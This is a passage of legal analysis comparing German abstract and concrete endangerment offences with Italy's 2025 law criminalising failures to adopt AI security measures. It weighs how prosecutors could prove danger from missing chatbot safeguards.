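Criminal law can also intervene before anyone is hurt, and it distinguishes abstract from concrete danger. Under section 316 of the German Criminal Code, driving while unfit because of alcohol is a crime even on an empty road. This is an abstract endangerment offence. The legislature considers drunk driving dangerous in general, so the prosecutor does not have to show that the driver endangered anyone. Section 315c allows a much longer sentence if the driver endangers another person or valuable property. For this concrete endangerment offence, courts usually look for a near miss, in which only luck prevented an accident.

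Critics object that abstract endangerment offences punish harmless conduct. Someone who drives home drunk at four in the morning and meets nobody has not endangered anyone, yet the state convicts them because of what other drunk drivers do. A rule that closes a road may treat careful and careless drivers alike, but a criminal conviction blames a particular person and should depend on what that person did.

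The usual reply is that the driver did wrong by taking a risk that nobody in that condition can control. Whether a child crosses the road is a matter of luck. Drivers are also poor judges of their own fitness, especially after drinking, so a rule that let them decide when the road was safe would protect nobody. This reply is convincing for drunk driving, but less so when people can rule out the danger. In 1975 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered an exception to the offence of setting fire to a home, for an arsonist who had made absolutely certain that nobody was inside. The court had in mind only very small buildings that one can see are empty at a glance.

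An abstract endangerment offence for AI might punish anyone who offers a medical chatbot without the required dose check. The argument about control applies here too, since a provider cannot predict which user will follow a bad answer. But the conduct is harder to define than drunk driving, where German courts treat a blood alcohol level of 1.1 per mille as proof that a driver is unfit. Most AI safeguards have no comparable threshold, and the state of the art can change within months. Leaving out a safeguard also resembles burning down an empty hut if the provider has good evidence that its model cannot cause the harm.

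### Italy's choice of concrete danger

Article 24 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 authorised the government to create one or more crimes for intentionally or negligently failing to adopt or update security measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems. The failure must create a concrete, rather than abstract, danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state.

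The law gave the government twelve months from its entry into force in October 2025 to create these crimes by legislative decree, and nobody can commit them until a decree defines them. The law itself made it a crime to spread deceptive deepfakes of people without their consent, but only if the victim suffers actual unjust harm.

The offence probably requires concrete danger partly because it describes the conduct so broadly. "Security measures" could mean anything from a filter to a staff training course, and the offence covers professional users as well as developers. Without the requirement, a doctor's practice that negligently postponed an update could commit a crime even if the update had no effect on any patient. Under Italian constitutional law, a crime should also harm or endanger a protected interest. Abstract endangerment offences are allowed if the presumption of danger is reasonable,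 but this is difficult to show for such varied systems and measures. The AI Act already provides for fines when companies neglect their duties, whether or not anyone was in danger, so requiring concrete danger reserves criminal punishment for worse cases.

Because of this restraint, prosecutors may rarely be able to prove the offence. A near miss on the road often has witnesses, but if a chatbot recommends a fatal dose and the patient checks with a pharmacist first, probably nobody will tell the police. Prosecutors would need the record of the conversation and would have to show that the missing safeguard would have stopped the answer. Showing this is difficult with an opaque model, although they could run the same request many times with and without the safeguard. Criminal courts cannot fill the remaining gap in proof with the presumptions of the Product Liability Directive, because the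 accused is presumed innocent.

Requiring concrete danger is therefore defensible for ordinary safeguards, as long as regulators can fine companies for the abstract danger. It is less suitable for safeguards meant to stop AI systems from helping people make pathogens, because a concrete danger may arise only once someone has begun to make one. A legislature could instead punish managers who knowingly switch off a specific safeguard of this kind that a regulator has ordered. Prosecutors could prove this from the company's records, and the managers would have known exactly what the law forbade.
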